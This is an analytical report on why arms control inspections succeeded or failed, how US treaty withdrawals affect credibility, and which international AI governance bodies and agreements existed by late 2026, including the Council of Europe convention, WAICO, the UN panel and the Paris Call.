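Coe and Vaynman cover a good range of cases, but they have no independent measure of how dangerous an inspection would have been. They rely mostly on officials' statements, and officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons can always claim that it threatens national security.

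### Why Moscow accepted inspectors

In the first round of talks on the missile treaty, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors could use the same right to study stealth technology and radar, and the CIA recommended giving up on inspections. The second round succeeded partly because the Americans proposed much narrower inspections, using the scanner at a single factory.

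Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about what they needed to hide. They came to suspect that the armed forces opposed inspections mainly to conceal waste and incompetence. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986 about inspections of conventional forces, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, warned that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions in Europe were. The civilians outvoted him. Inspections may even have been useful to Gorbachev, because he could learn more about his own military from them.

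This doesn't fit well with a model that treats each state as a single decision-maker. Exposure threatened the generals' reputations more than the country, so how much openness Moscow would accept depended on who was deciding. The theory works better if the danger of exposure includes danger to the people in charge, as it clearly did for Saddam.

Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (February 2026) explains the timing differently. She argues that political upheaval in one country can open the way to inspections by making its rival less certain of what that country will do. The rival does not need to believe that the new leaders are trustworthy. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the rival gains 10 from an agreement if the country complies and loses 30 if it cheats. Inspections reduce that loss to 3 by catching cheating early, but carrying them out reduces the rival's payoff by 1.

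| Chance that the rival cheats | Value without inspections | Value with inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | −26 | −2.7 |
| 60 percent | −14 | 1.2 |

An agreement with strict inspections becomes worth the risk when a state grows less sure that its rival will cheat, even if it still expects cheating. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republicans' losses in the 1986 elections.

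Vaynman has collected about 225 arms control agreements made since 1713, so her argument does not rest on this treaty alone. The treaty is weak evidence for it, though, because Gorbachev turned out to be a reformer, and it is hard to tell whether the Americans were responding to uncertainty about him or to early signs of real change. Upheaval can also prevent inspections. Gorbachev and Yeltsin faced far more of it between 1990 and 1992, and neither could force the military to open its biological laboratories.

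### How far regime type explains the difference

The Soviet Union was a one-party state led by Gorbachev when it let inspectors count its missiles under the INF Treaty. Two years later, with Gorbachev still in charge, it was still lying about its biological weapons laboratories. Neither regime type nor the change of leadership can therefore explain by itself why the INF Treaty worked and the Biological Weapons Convention did not.

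Counting missiles by satellite worked better for the 1972 SALT I agreement than for the 1987 INF Treaty. The INF missiles travelled on mobile launchers that could move at night, so the United States did not trust satellites to find them all. They were still much easier to inspect than biological weapons, because they were large and came from known factories. Satellites cannot see what is growing in a laboratory, and a tank for growing bacteria can make either vaccines or weapons. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) studies how this mixture of civilian and military uses affects arms control. The same problem matters for checking AI chips and data centres.

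The missiles were also legal and known to everyone, so Gorbachev could give them up without confessing to anything, whereas opening the biological laboratories would have exposed a violation that had lasted more than a decade. This was essentially the objection Yazov made to the foreign ministry. Iraq had stopped its programmes and the Soviet Union had not, yet both governments kept inspectors out, so outsiders can infer little from a refusal alone about whether a state is cheating.

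Regime type helps explain how the Soviet Union kept such a large programme secret for so long. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported that the Biological Weapons Convention had come into force but left out the articles stating what it prohibited. No independent legislature could investigate, and the KGB had two departments in every institute. In 1990, after Gorbachev relaxed censorship, Soviet magazines began to demand the truth about Sverdlovsk. Coe and Vaynman expect rivals to make arms agreements more often when both are open societies, but they have not tested this.

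Some sceptics doubt that inspections would solve the problem. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that hostile states will not give up weapons they consider critical, and that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. In 1990, the American and British governments kept their protests private and were wary of weakening Gorbachev, which fits the claim about Washington. The missile treaty fits the claim about hostile states less well, since the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, though a sceptic could reply that it no longer considered them critical.

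### The American rejection of biological inspections

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add inspections. On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected both the draft and any further attempt to negotiate an agreement of that kind (Rissanen, 2001, *United States Rejects Protocol*), and the talks collapsed.

USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives the American reasons for opposing the protocol. The United States had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of sites that could do relevant work, and inspectors would see only a small, almost random selection of them. Most visits would be to countries unlikely to cheat. Inspections could also reveal company secrets and weaken the American biodefence programme, which Mahley said was the largest that any participant had described. He argued that more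 intrusive inspections would increase these risks and still not provide reliable information.

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the United States believed that no level of openness could satisfy both requirements. The talks might have failed anyway, because other governments wanted to abolish export controls on biotechnology and remove protections for company secrets.

Mahley was probably right that routine visits to a sample of sites would miss a well-hidden programme. But he went too far in suggesting that even the most intrusive inspections would reveal nothing useful. Visitors learned useful things in two Soviet cases, though in both they already knew where to look. The British and American experts who visited Biopreparat in 1991 learned enough to strengthen their suspicions, even though their hosts were lying, and Meselson's team solved the Sverdlovsk case once it could see the evidence.

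Moscow and Washington both kept inspectors out of their laboratories, but Moscow was hiding a banned weapons programme, while Washington said it was protecting a legal defence programme and private companies. American leaders also needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate to approve a treaty, an obstacle Soviet leaders did not face, and Mahley said parts of the draft made it unlikely that the United States could ever join.

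## American withdrawals and the problem of changing governments

The Senate's two-thirds rule also shaped the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which President Barack Obama's administration never submitted as a treaty. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, even though inspectors kept reporting that Iran was complying. Better inspections could not have prevented this withdrawal, though they were the obvious remedy for Soviet cheating.

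### The Iran nuclear deal

Iran reached the agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It accepted limits on its nuclear programme, many of them for 10 to 15 years, and in return the others lifted many of their sanctions. For example, Iran could keep only 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, at no more than 3.67 percent purity. Power plants use uranium at roughly that level, while nuclear weapons usually need about 90 percent.

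When a congressional committee asked the secretary of state, John Kerry, why the Iran nuclear deal was not a treaty, he answered, "you can't pass a treaty anymore." Groves (2015), in *What John Kerry Gets Wrong About the Senate*, called this a bad reason to avoid the Senate's scrutiny. But Kerry was right that the deal lacked the votes for a treaty, which needed the support of 67 senators. A law passed that spring gave Congress 60 days to reject the deal, and 58 senators tried to do so. They failed only because they needed 60 votes to end the debate. No Republican in either house voted for the deal.

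The result was weaker than the "measly executive agreement" Groves called it. The State Department later said that it was a set of political commitments, which nobody had signed. Iran knew the risk, because 47 Republican senators had warned its leaders in an open letter in March 2015 that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen".

Before the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, Yukiya Amano, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the agency's board that its inspectors had access to every site they needed to visit. When Trump announced the exit on 8 May 2018, he objected that the deal's limits on enrichment would expire. He did not accuse Iran of violating the terms, according to UN News' *Iran deal represents ‘significant verification gain’* (2018). Critics also complained that the deal did not cover missiles. Iran could not have answered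 these objections by complying, because they were about what the deal allowed. On 9 May, Amano confirmed that Iran was still keeping its commitments, in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano Following President Trump's Announcement* (2018).

Iran stayed within the limits for about a year. Amano still reported compliance that November, two weeks after the last American sanctions returned, according to Tasnim's *Iran Honoring Commitments under JCPOA, IAEA Says*. From mid-2019 Iran broke one limit after another, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 percent. When President Joe Biden tried to revive the deal, Iran asked for a guarantee that a later president would not leave again, and the American negotiators replied that no president could give one.

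Iran had 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium by 13 June 2025, according to an IAEA estimate reported in EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). That day, Israel began a 12-day war against Iran that the United States later joined. The old deal would have kept the 300-kilogram limit until about 2031. Iran might have cheated before then, or expanded quickly afterwards, but leaving the deal did not produce the stricter one that Trump wanted.

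It also left the inspectors knowing much less. Iran has not let them into the bombed sites since the war, and nobody outside Iran can say where the uranium is, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. In the quarter before that November report, the inspectors inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. They have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared last year, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

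A second war began in February 2026. On 17 June Trump signed an interim agreement with Iran to end it, the Islamabad Memorandum, and the White House sent the text to Congress the next day (The News International, *Text of interim US-Iran agreement sent to Congress*, 2026). Senators from both parties had already demanded a review (Roll Call, *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say*, 2026). Within about a month, the United States had carried out new strikes and Iran had suspended the memorandum (Pakistan Today, *Iran–US Diplomacy Crumbles as Crisis Nears the Brink*, 2026). The same president was in office throughout, so agreements can also collapse without a change of government.

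### Paris, the missile treaty and the 66 organisations

The United States has left several other agreements that earlier presidents had joined:

| Agreement | How the United States joined | How it left |
|---|---|---|
| Paris climate agreement | Obama joined in 2016 without a Senate vote | Left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021, left again in January 2026 |
| INF Treaty on missiles | The Senate approved it in 1988 by 93 votes to 5 | Left in August 2019, after six months' notice |
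| UN climate convention | The Senate approved it in 1992 | Trump ordered the exit in January 2026 |

The withdrawal from the INF Treaty differs from the others because the United States had complained about Russian violations for years, and NATO allies shared the complaint. Vladimir Putin had led Russia for most of that time, so a long-serving autocrat can also be an unreliable partner.

The order to leave the climate convention came in a memorandum of 7 January 2026 that covered 66 bodies, 31 of them part of the United Nations. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) said that these bodies no longer served American interests. The list, in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), ranges from the International Cotton Advisory Committee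 to the UN Population Fund. Trump said he was still reviewing other organisations and treaties.

None of the 66 organizations on the withdrawal list is mainly an AI body, but several do some work on AI. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online, has a task force on AI. The UN University researches AI, and the UN System Chief Executives Board has written principles for the UN's own use of it. The list does not include the IAEA, which is often suggested as a model for an AI inspectorate, or the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union, which both do more on AI than any organization on the list. The order therefore did little direct damage to cooperation on AI, though it gives other governments another reason to doubt that the United States will stay in any new institution.

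### Why democracies might be better partners

This record fits poorly with a well-known theory that democracies make more credible promises. The theory draws on *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994), which modelled a military crisis as a contest in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down in public is punished at home, and these "audience costs" grow as the confrontation continues. A threat is therefore more believable from a leader whose public can punish a retreat.

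Other researchers applied the idea to agreements. Suppose a leader would gain 5 by breaking an agreement but lose 8 because voters would punish the breach. The leader does better to keep the agreement, and foreign governments can work this out in advance. But a successor may lose nothing by breaking it, and one who won an election by promising to leave, as Trump did with the Iran deal, could lose the 8 by staying in.

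Robert Putnam described a different advantage in 1988. He argued that leaders play "two-level games" because they have to satisfy both a foreign government and the people at home who must approve the result. He called the deals that could win approval at home a country's "win-set". An agreement is possible only if the countries' win-sets overlap.

Suppose two countries are negotiating how many inspections to allow each year. One legislature would approve up to 60 and the other insists on at least 40, so they could agree on any number from 40 to 60. If the first country starts requiring a two-thirds vote instead of a simple majority, the most it can accept might fall to 45, leaving only 40 to 45. If it fell to 35, no agreement would be possible. However, an agreement approved by two thirds would be more likely to last, because it would need support from politicians who might later be in power.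 A small win-set (the range of agreements a legislature would approve) also helps a country bargain, since its negotiator can truthfully say that the legislature would reject anything more.

The evidence that democracies generally cooperate more is mixed. *Why Democracies Cooperate More* modelled leaders who must balance the demands of voters against those of special interests, and found that states were more likely to sign trade agreements as they became more democratic. In *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, Leeds (1999) found that two democracies cooperate more readily than a democracy and an autocracy, but so do two autocracies. Lai and Reiter examined every pair of states in *Democracy, Political Similarity, and International Alliances, 1816-1992*. They found that after 1945, states with similar regimes were more likely to form alliances,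 but two democracies were no more likely to do so than two autocracies.

These results suggest that similarity matters at least as much as democracy, which is bad news for agreements between the United States and China. They are also better evidence of who signs agreements than of who keeps them. If democratic leaders expect to be punished for breaking a promise, they may avoid making difficult ones, so the promises they do make will look unusually reliable.

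### Autocrats with audiences, and voters who don't mind

The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that many autocrats also face audiences. These are the generals or party officials who can remove the leader, provided they can plot without the leader finding out. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did not control his own secret police, and in 1964 his colleagues deposed him after getting the KGB's cooperation. Nearly all of them kept their jobs, so they had little to lose from his fall. Between 1976 and 1983, Argentina's junta removed three of its own presidents.

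Using data on military disputes, Weeks found that most kinds of autocracy were about as good as democracies at making credible threats. The exceptions were dictators with personal control over the police and appointments, some monarchies, and regimes too new or unstable for outsiders to judge. Her data are about threats, so they are only indirect evidence on treaties. But if she is right, a Chinese promise was probably more credible when senior party leaders shared power than it is now that Xi Jinping has abolished the presidential term limit and purged many top generals. AI could make this worse, because a ruler who could use it to monitor every colleague would be harder to depose, and so harder for foreigners to trust.

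It is also unclear how much democratic publics punish broken promises. Researchers who looked for this punishment, known as audience costs, in crises since 1945 found hardly any. Leaders seldom made threats they could not back out of, and the public cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched what the leader had said.

The Iran deal fits this pattern. A CNN poll in May 2018 found that 63 percent of Americans thought the United States should stay in the deal, but leaving did Trump no obvious political harm. Republican politicians had opposed the deal from the start, so many of his supporters saw the withdrawal as keeping a promise. Audience costs therefore do little to protect an agreement when only one party sees it as its own commitment.

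### The arithmetic of turnover

If an agreement has the same chance of ending every year, then:

chance that it lasts n years = (1 − yearly chance of exit)ⁿ

| Yearly chance of exit | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

An agreement is less likely to last when it depends on more countries staying in. If one essential member has a 5 percent chance of leaving each year, the agreement has a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years. Adding a second essential member with the same, independent chance of leaving lowers that to 36 percent.

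These odds can prevent an agreement that both sides want. Suppose a country gives up 25 at the start to join and gains 4 in each of the next ten years that the agreement survives. If the agreement were certain to last, the country would gain 40. If the other side has a 5 percent chance of leaving each year, the country can expect to gain about 30, so joining is still worthwhile. At 10 percent, it can expect only about 23, so it should refuse. Iran was in a similar position, since it had to ship out uranium and dismantle equipment before it got relief from sanctions, which the United States could reimpose almost at once.

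The risk of withdrawal is concentrated after elections. The White House changed party in six of the nine presidential elections from 1992 to 2024. Suppose the party opposed to an agreement has an even chance of winning each election. If that party always withdraws when it wins, the agreement has a 25 percent chance of surviving two elections. If it withdraws after only one in ten wins, the chance is about 90 percent. The agreement's survival therefore depends far more on whether the opposition accepts it than on how often governments change.

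A change of government can also repair cooperation. McGillivray and Smith (2000) argue that foreign governments often direct their distrust at a particular leader, so relations start afresh under the next one. The American return to the Paris agreement in 2021 is an example. But this works best where a temporary withdrawal does little harm. Other countries could wait for the United States to resume cutting emissions, whereas a state that left an AI agreement and trained a much more powerful system would still have that system when it rejoined.

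### Designs that outlast a government

Ratified treaties seem to last longer than executive agreements, which need at most a simple majority in each house of Congress. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko studied 7,966 American agreements from 1982 to 2012, of which about 5 percent were treaties and the rest executive agreements. A typical agreement had a 15 percent chance of ending during the period if it was a treaty and a 50 percent chance if it was an executive agreement, or about 0.5 and 2.3 percent a year if the risk was constant. The gap remained after Nyarko controlled for the subject, the president and the partner country.

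If treaties outlast executive agreements because the effort of winning Senate approval signals commitment, the gap should be wider when a president has less support in the Senate. It was only slightly wider. A treaty's yearly risk of ending was about 73 percent lower than an executive agreement's when Senate support was weak, and 69 percent lower when it was strong. Nyarko calls this result preliminary.

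Koremenos (2019) disputes the use of duration to measure how serious a commitment is. An agreement to run a two-year project should end after two years, and its ending breaks no promise. Presidents may also choose the treaty route for agreements that already have broad support, and that support would then explain much of the difference in duration. The Iran deal lacked the Senate votes needed for a treaty, and calling it one would not have changed that.

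Obama's other major nuclear agreement suggests that the votes matter. The Senate approved New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, by 71 votes to 26 in 2010. Trump disliked it but did not leave it in his first term, and it remained in force until it expired in February 2026. (Russia had stopped taking part in 2023.)

Even a ratified treaty is not very secure in the United States, because presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate. Congress can try to prevent this with ordinary laws, as it did in 2023 when it prohibited presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. No court has ruled on the prohibition, and a president could ignore the alliance without formally leaving it. Laws that carry out an agreement at home may be more useful, since agencies and courts must keep applying them whatever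 the president thinks of the agreement.

An exit delay can keep a country in an agreement until after an election. Trump announced in June 2017 that he would leave the Paris agreement, but its rules did not let any member leave until four years after it took effect, so the United States was out for only 107 days before Biden brought it back. When Trump withdrew again, the delay was only one year, and the exit took effect with three years of his term left. Formal membership also did not make the first Trump administration cut emissions. A delay in leaving an AI agreement would help most if inspections had to continue until the exit took effect, so that other countries could see what the departing state was building.

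An agreement is safest when organised groups would lose money if it ended. In April 2017 Trump was close to leaving the North American Free Trade Agreement. Farmers and businesses objected, his agriculture secretary showed him a map of the places that would suffer, and he renegotiated the agreement instead. The Iran deal had few such defenders, because most American companies still could not trade with Iran. Boeing was an exception, but it put up little resistance when it lost its Iranian aircraft orders. An AI agreement that only restricted companies would probably be just as vulnerable. If it also gave compliant companies access to foreign markets, they would have a reason to defend it, but also a reason to lobby for weaker limits.

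## The international AI bodies and agreements that exist

No international AI agreement yet has defenders like the farmers who helped save the North American Free Trade Agreement, because nobody would lose much if one ended. By autumn 2026 governments had signed two AI treaties, but neither yet had the ratifications needed to take effect. The other arrangements are advisory or voluntary.

| Body or agreement | Legal force | Members' regime types | Powers | Main exemptions | State in December 2026 |
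|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Binding on parties that ratify | 20 states and the EU, mostly democracies | Reviews members' reports | National security, defence, most unreleased systems | Needs five ratifications; had one by late October |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | None | All types | Reports and discussion | Military AI | Both operating |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Binding on states that ratify, but with few duties | 38 states, about three quarters of them autocracies | Training, matching suppliers with users, coordinating standards | Military AI | Needs three ratifications; China's came first, in November |
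| Network of AI safety institutes | None | Mostly democracies, plus Singapore, an electoral autocracy | Joint testing and research | None needed, as it is voluntary | Operating under a new name |
| Paris Call | None | Five democracies and Bahrain, a closed autocracy | None | Outside testing only "where appropriate" | Open to new signers |
| US–China talks | None published | An electoral democracy and a closed autocracy | A dialogue and an incident channel | Unknown | No joint text on AI limits |

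### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduces the text. Members of the convention must assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, give people a way to challenge AI decisions that seriously affect their rights, and consider whether to ban some uses. They report to a conference of all the members, which has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone.

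Signing a treaty shows that a state intends to join, but the state is bound only once it ratifies. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada. By late October 2026, only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May. According to Eunews, the convention takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, at least three of which must be Council of Europe members. Even if the four others needed ratified this December, it could not take effect before April 2027.

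The convention has wide exemptions. Members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these must still comply with international human rights law. It does not cover national defence, or most research on unreleased systems, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. The convention would therefore cover a welfare fraud system like Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck, but not the autonomous weapons that Anthropic and the Defense Department argued about.

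The convention only partly covers private companies. A member must apply it to public authorities and to companies working for them. For all other companies, the member can either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which. Norway chose to apply the principles in full, the EU said it would do so through its own AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. The option was a compromise with governments, including the US government, that did not want the convention to regulate their companies directly. If the United States ratified, it could leave its AI developers with much lighter duties than Norway's.

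### Do rights agreements exclude autocracies?

At first sight, the convention is good evidence that they do. Neither China nor Russia has signed it. Azerbaijan and Türkiye, two autocracies in the Council of Europe, were free to sign but had not by October.

But the test is partly skewed, because at this stage only Council of Europe members, the EU and countries that took part in the negotiations can sign. China took no part, and Russia lost its membership in 2022 after invading Ukraine. Several democracies that took part, such as Australia and Mexico, have not signed. Georgia signed on the first day, four months after its parliament passed a law labelling many foreign-funded groups as agents of foreign influence.

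Autocracies also join rights treaties when joining constrains them little. China ratified the UN convention against torture in 1988, with a reservation that exempted it from the treaty's inquiry procedure. An AI treaty that relied on members' own reports would be similarly easy for an autocrat to accept. Strict enforcement would probably keep autocracies out more reliably than rights language does, but no AI agreement has included it.

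### The United Nations

The UN includes every type of regime, and its AI bodies have very little power. In August 2025 the General Assembly set the terms for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who serve as individuals and summarise the evidence each year without telling governments what to do. The dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments and others, first held in July 2026. Neither deals with military AI.

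The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, argues that these bodies cannot produce binding rules, and he saw no discussion of a UN treaty on AI.

On 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The General Assembly could pass a resolution that quickly, but it would not be binding. A treaty would almost certainly take longer. The Council of Europe began negotiating its convention in 2022 with a much smaller and more like-minded group, and the convention is still not in force. Guterres's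 term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to do nearly all the persuading.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and it had 38 founding members by November. The agreement takes effect once three countries ratify it. China was the first to do so, when its legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua.

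Any state may join WAICO, whatever its regime. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists the first 37 members. By a rough count using V-Dem's categories, about three quarters are autocracies, compared with about half of all countries, though several are borderline cases. The members include China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, but also democracies such as Brazil, South Africa and Senegal. Georgia joined in July, so it has now signed both the Council of Europe's convention and China's agreement.

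WAICO is limited to civilian AI. According to Magliveras, the organisation will train people, match countries that need AI with suppliers, encourage open-source software, and coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards. Members must pay annual contributions and can leave with a year's notice. The agreement itself does not restrict which AI systems anyone may build.

The council's voting rules could matter more later. The council tries to reach consensus, but if it fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide, and a meeting needs two thirds of all members. With 38 members, 26 countries could hold a meeting and 18 of them could carry a decision, which is fewer than half of the membership. If only three countries had ratified, two could hold a meeting, but both would have to agree to any decision.

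Magliveras thinks WAICO might adopt binding principles and use them to influence the UN, but the evidence so far points to a smaller role. One contributor to CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful", but urges Europe to worry about Serbia's membership. Another doubts that WAICO should be understood as a norm-setting body.

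China's offer is mostly practical. At the launch, Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and help for 30 countries with a weather-warning system, according to *Beijing offers countries of the Global South an alternative*, by Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) points out that Kimi K3, a Chinese company's model that anyone can download and run, came close to the best American models in August at a much lower price. A health ministry in Senegal could want such a model even if it does not admire China's political system.

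Coordinating technical standards could still have political effects. A government that builds its public services on Chinese models and standards may find them expensive to replace, and those models are often trained to apply China's censorship. SESEC considers it an open question whether members will shape the rules or simply adopt Chinese ones.

### The safety institutes and the Paris Call

The network of national AI safety institutes is the most technical of these arrangements. It began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The institutes study how to test advanced models and have run joint exercises, for example on whether their tests give the same results in different languages. In late 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI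 Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The network cannot make a company hand over a model or delay a release, but it can make national tests more consistent, which any later agreement on dangerous abilities would need. China is not a member, so the two countries with the most advanced AI do not test models together through it. Membership does not closely follow regime type. Singapore, an electoral autocracy with useful expertise, is a member, and Kenya belongs to both the network and WAICO.

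Six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched on 9 November 2026. The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and France's Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

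Macron said that participants in the talks supported independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers (Open Magazine, *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*). The declaration itself goes less far, promising outside testing only "where appropriate". Companies also promised mechanisms for shutting down their systems. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers the declaration too weak. That criticism seems fair, because the declaration sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk, so it would be hard to tell when a signer had broken it.

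Governments also seem to choose which declarations to sign based partly on who leads them. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, but France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later, France launched its own declaration. Britain has not signed the Paris Call, but it wants to take international AI norms to the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

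### The United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have made their own arrangements. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House recorded this in its written account of the meeting. The agreement covered only that decision, which neither government wanted to give to a machine.

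After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi then discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The accounts of that meeting differ:

- Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details.
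- China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".
- The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI.

The first two are in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported Bessent's statement and noted that it did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

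Bessent's version would go much further than the 2024 promise, because it covers every military decision, not only nuclear ones. It is also vaguer, so a government could count the 20-second checks reported for Israel's Lavender system as human involvement, even if critics said the human made no difference. Neither country could easily check the other, because satellite images can't show whether a drone waits for a person's approval.

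This somewhat supports the idea that rival powers can agree on narrow dangers they share. Both governments would suffer if an AI system attacked a bank or a power grid and each side blamed the other. An incident channel could reduce that risk without inspections, so it avoids the trade-off between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. The *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), a Cambridge policy paper, similarly argues for cooperation in specific areas instead of broad agreement on principles. It draws on 714 documents from the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO, which are good evidence of what governments discuss but much weaker evidence of what rivals will do for each other.

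Nobody has published detailed terms for the AI channel. When the United States and the Soviet Union set up their crisis hotline in 1963, they signed a memorandum that specified the equipment and the cable route. For the AI channel, it is not clear what counts as an incident or how quickly either side must report one. A company or ministry that had lost control of a system would also have good reasons to keep quiet, especially in a closed autocracy, where nobody else could reveal what had happened.

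### Broad membership and weak duties

Diplomats often say that an agreement can be broad or strict but not both. The more governments must agree, the more likely one of them is to reject a strict rule. If each government independently has a 90 percent chance of accepting inspections, the chance that all of them accept is about 53 percent with six governments and about 2 percent with 38.

The UN bodies and WAICO fit this pattern, with many members and few duties. The Council of Europe's convention has fewer members and imposes more duties. But the Paris Call includes only six governments and binds none of them, and the US–China talks have produced no published text. Small groups have not produced strict AI rules either, so a large membership cannot be the only obstacle.

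It is not always an obstacle. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members and allows international inspections. Its negotiators let willing countries start without the others, and members had to restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join. No AI agreement offers its members a comparable advantage. The calculation above also assumes that one refusal blocks everyone, but a treaty can usually go ahead without the country that refuses, though this helps little if that country is the United States or China.

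### Power and commercial interest

Regime type may matter less than what a government has to gain. One way to compare the two explanations is to ask which would have predicted the choices that look surprising:

| Choice | Does regime type predict it? | Does power or commercial interest predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China both stay out of the Paris Call | No | Yes, they have the most advanced AI to protect from limits |
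| Brazil and South Africa join WAICO | No | Yes, they can get training and cheaper technology |
| Bahrain signs the Paris Call | No | Probably, since Gulf states want to attract AI companies |
| China does not sign the European convention | Yes | Partly, as it prefers to lead its own body |
| The United States signs that convention in 2024 and opposes the UN panel in 2026 | No | No |

Countries' interests explain their membership in these bodies better than regime type does, but the comparison unfairly favors interests because almost any choice looks self-interested afterwards. If Brazil had stayed out of WAICO, for example, one could have said it was protecting its trade with the United States. The comparison would be more convincing if someone had written down what each explanation predicted before countries decided whether to join.

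Regime type better explains the content of the agreements. The Council of Europe's convention requires members to protect democratic processes, including fair access to public debate, which China could not do without changing how it governs. WAICO's founding agreement emphasises national sovereignty, so each member still decides how to use AI on its own people. An agreement between both groups would probably have to leave out domestic surveillance. It could still cover dangers such as AI-designed pathogens, because neither kind of government needs those to stay in power.

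Neither explanation accounts for the American reversal. The United States had the leading AI companies both in 2024, when it signed the convention and hosted the safety institutes' first meeting, and in February 2025, when it refused to sign a statement on inclusive AI at a summit in Paris. China and dozens of other countries supported the statement. V-Dem has since lowered its rating of American democracy, but the refusal came three weeks after the change of president, too early for much of that decline to have happened. A different party had taken office, with a different view of the disadvantages of international rules.

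## A draft treaty to stop the development of superintelligence

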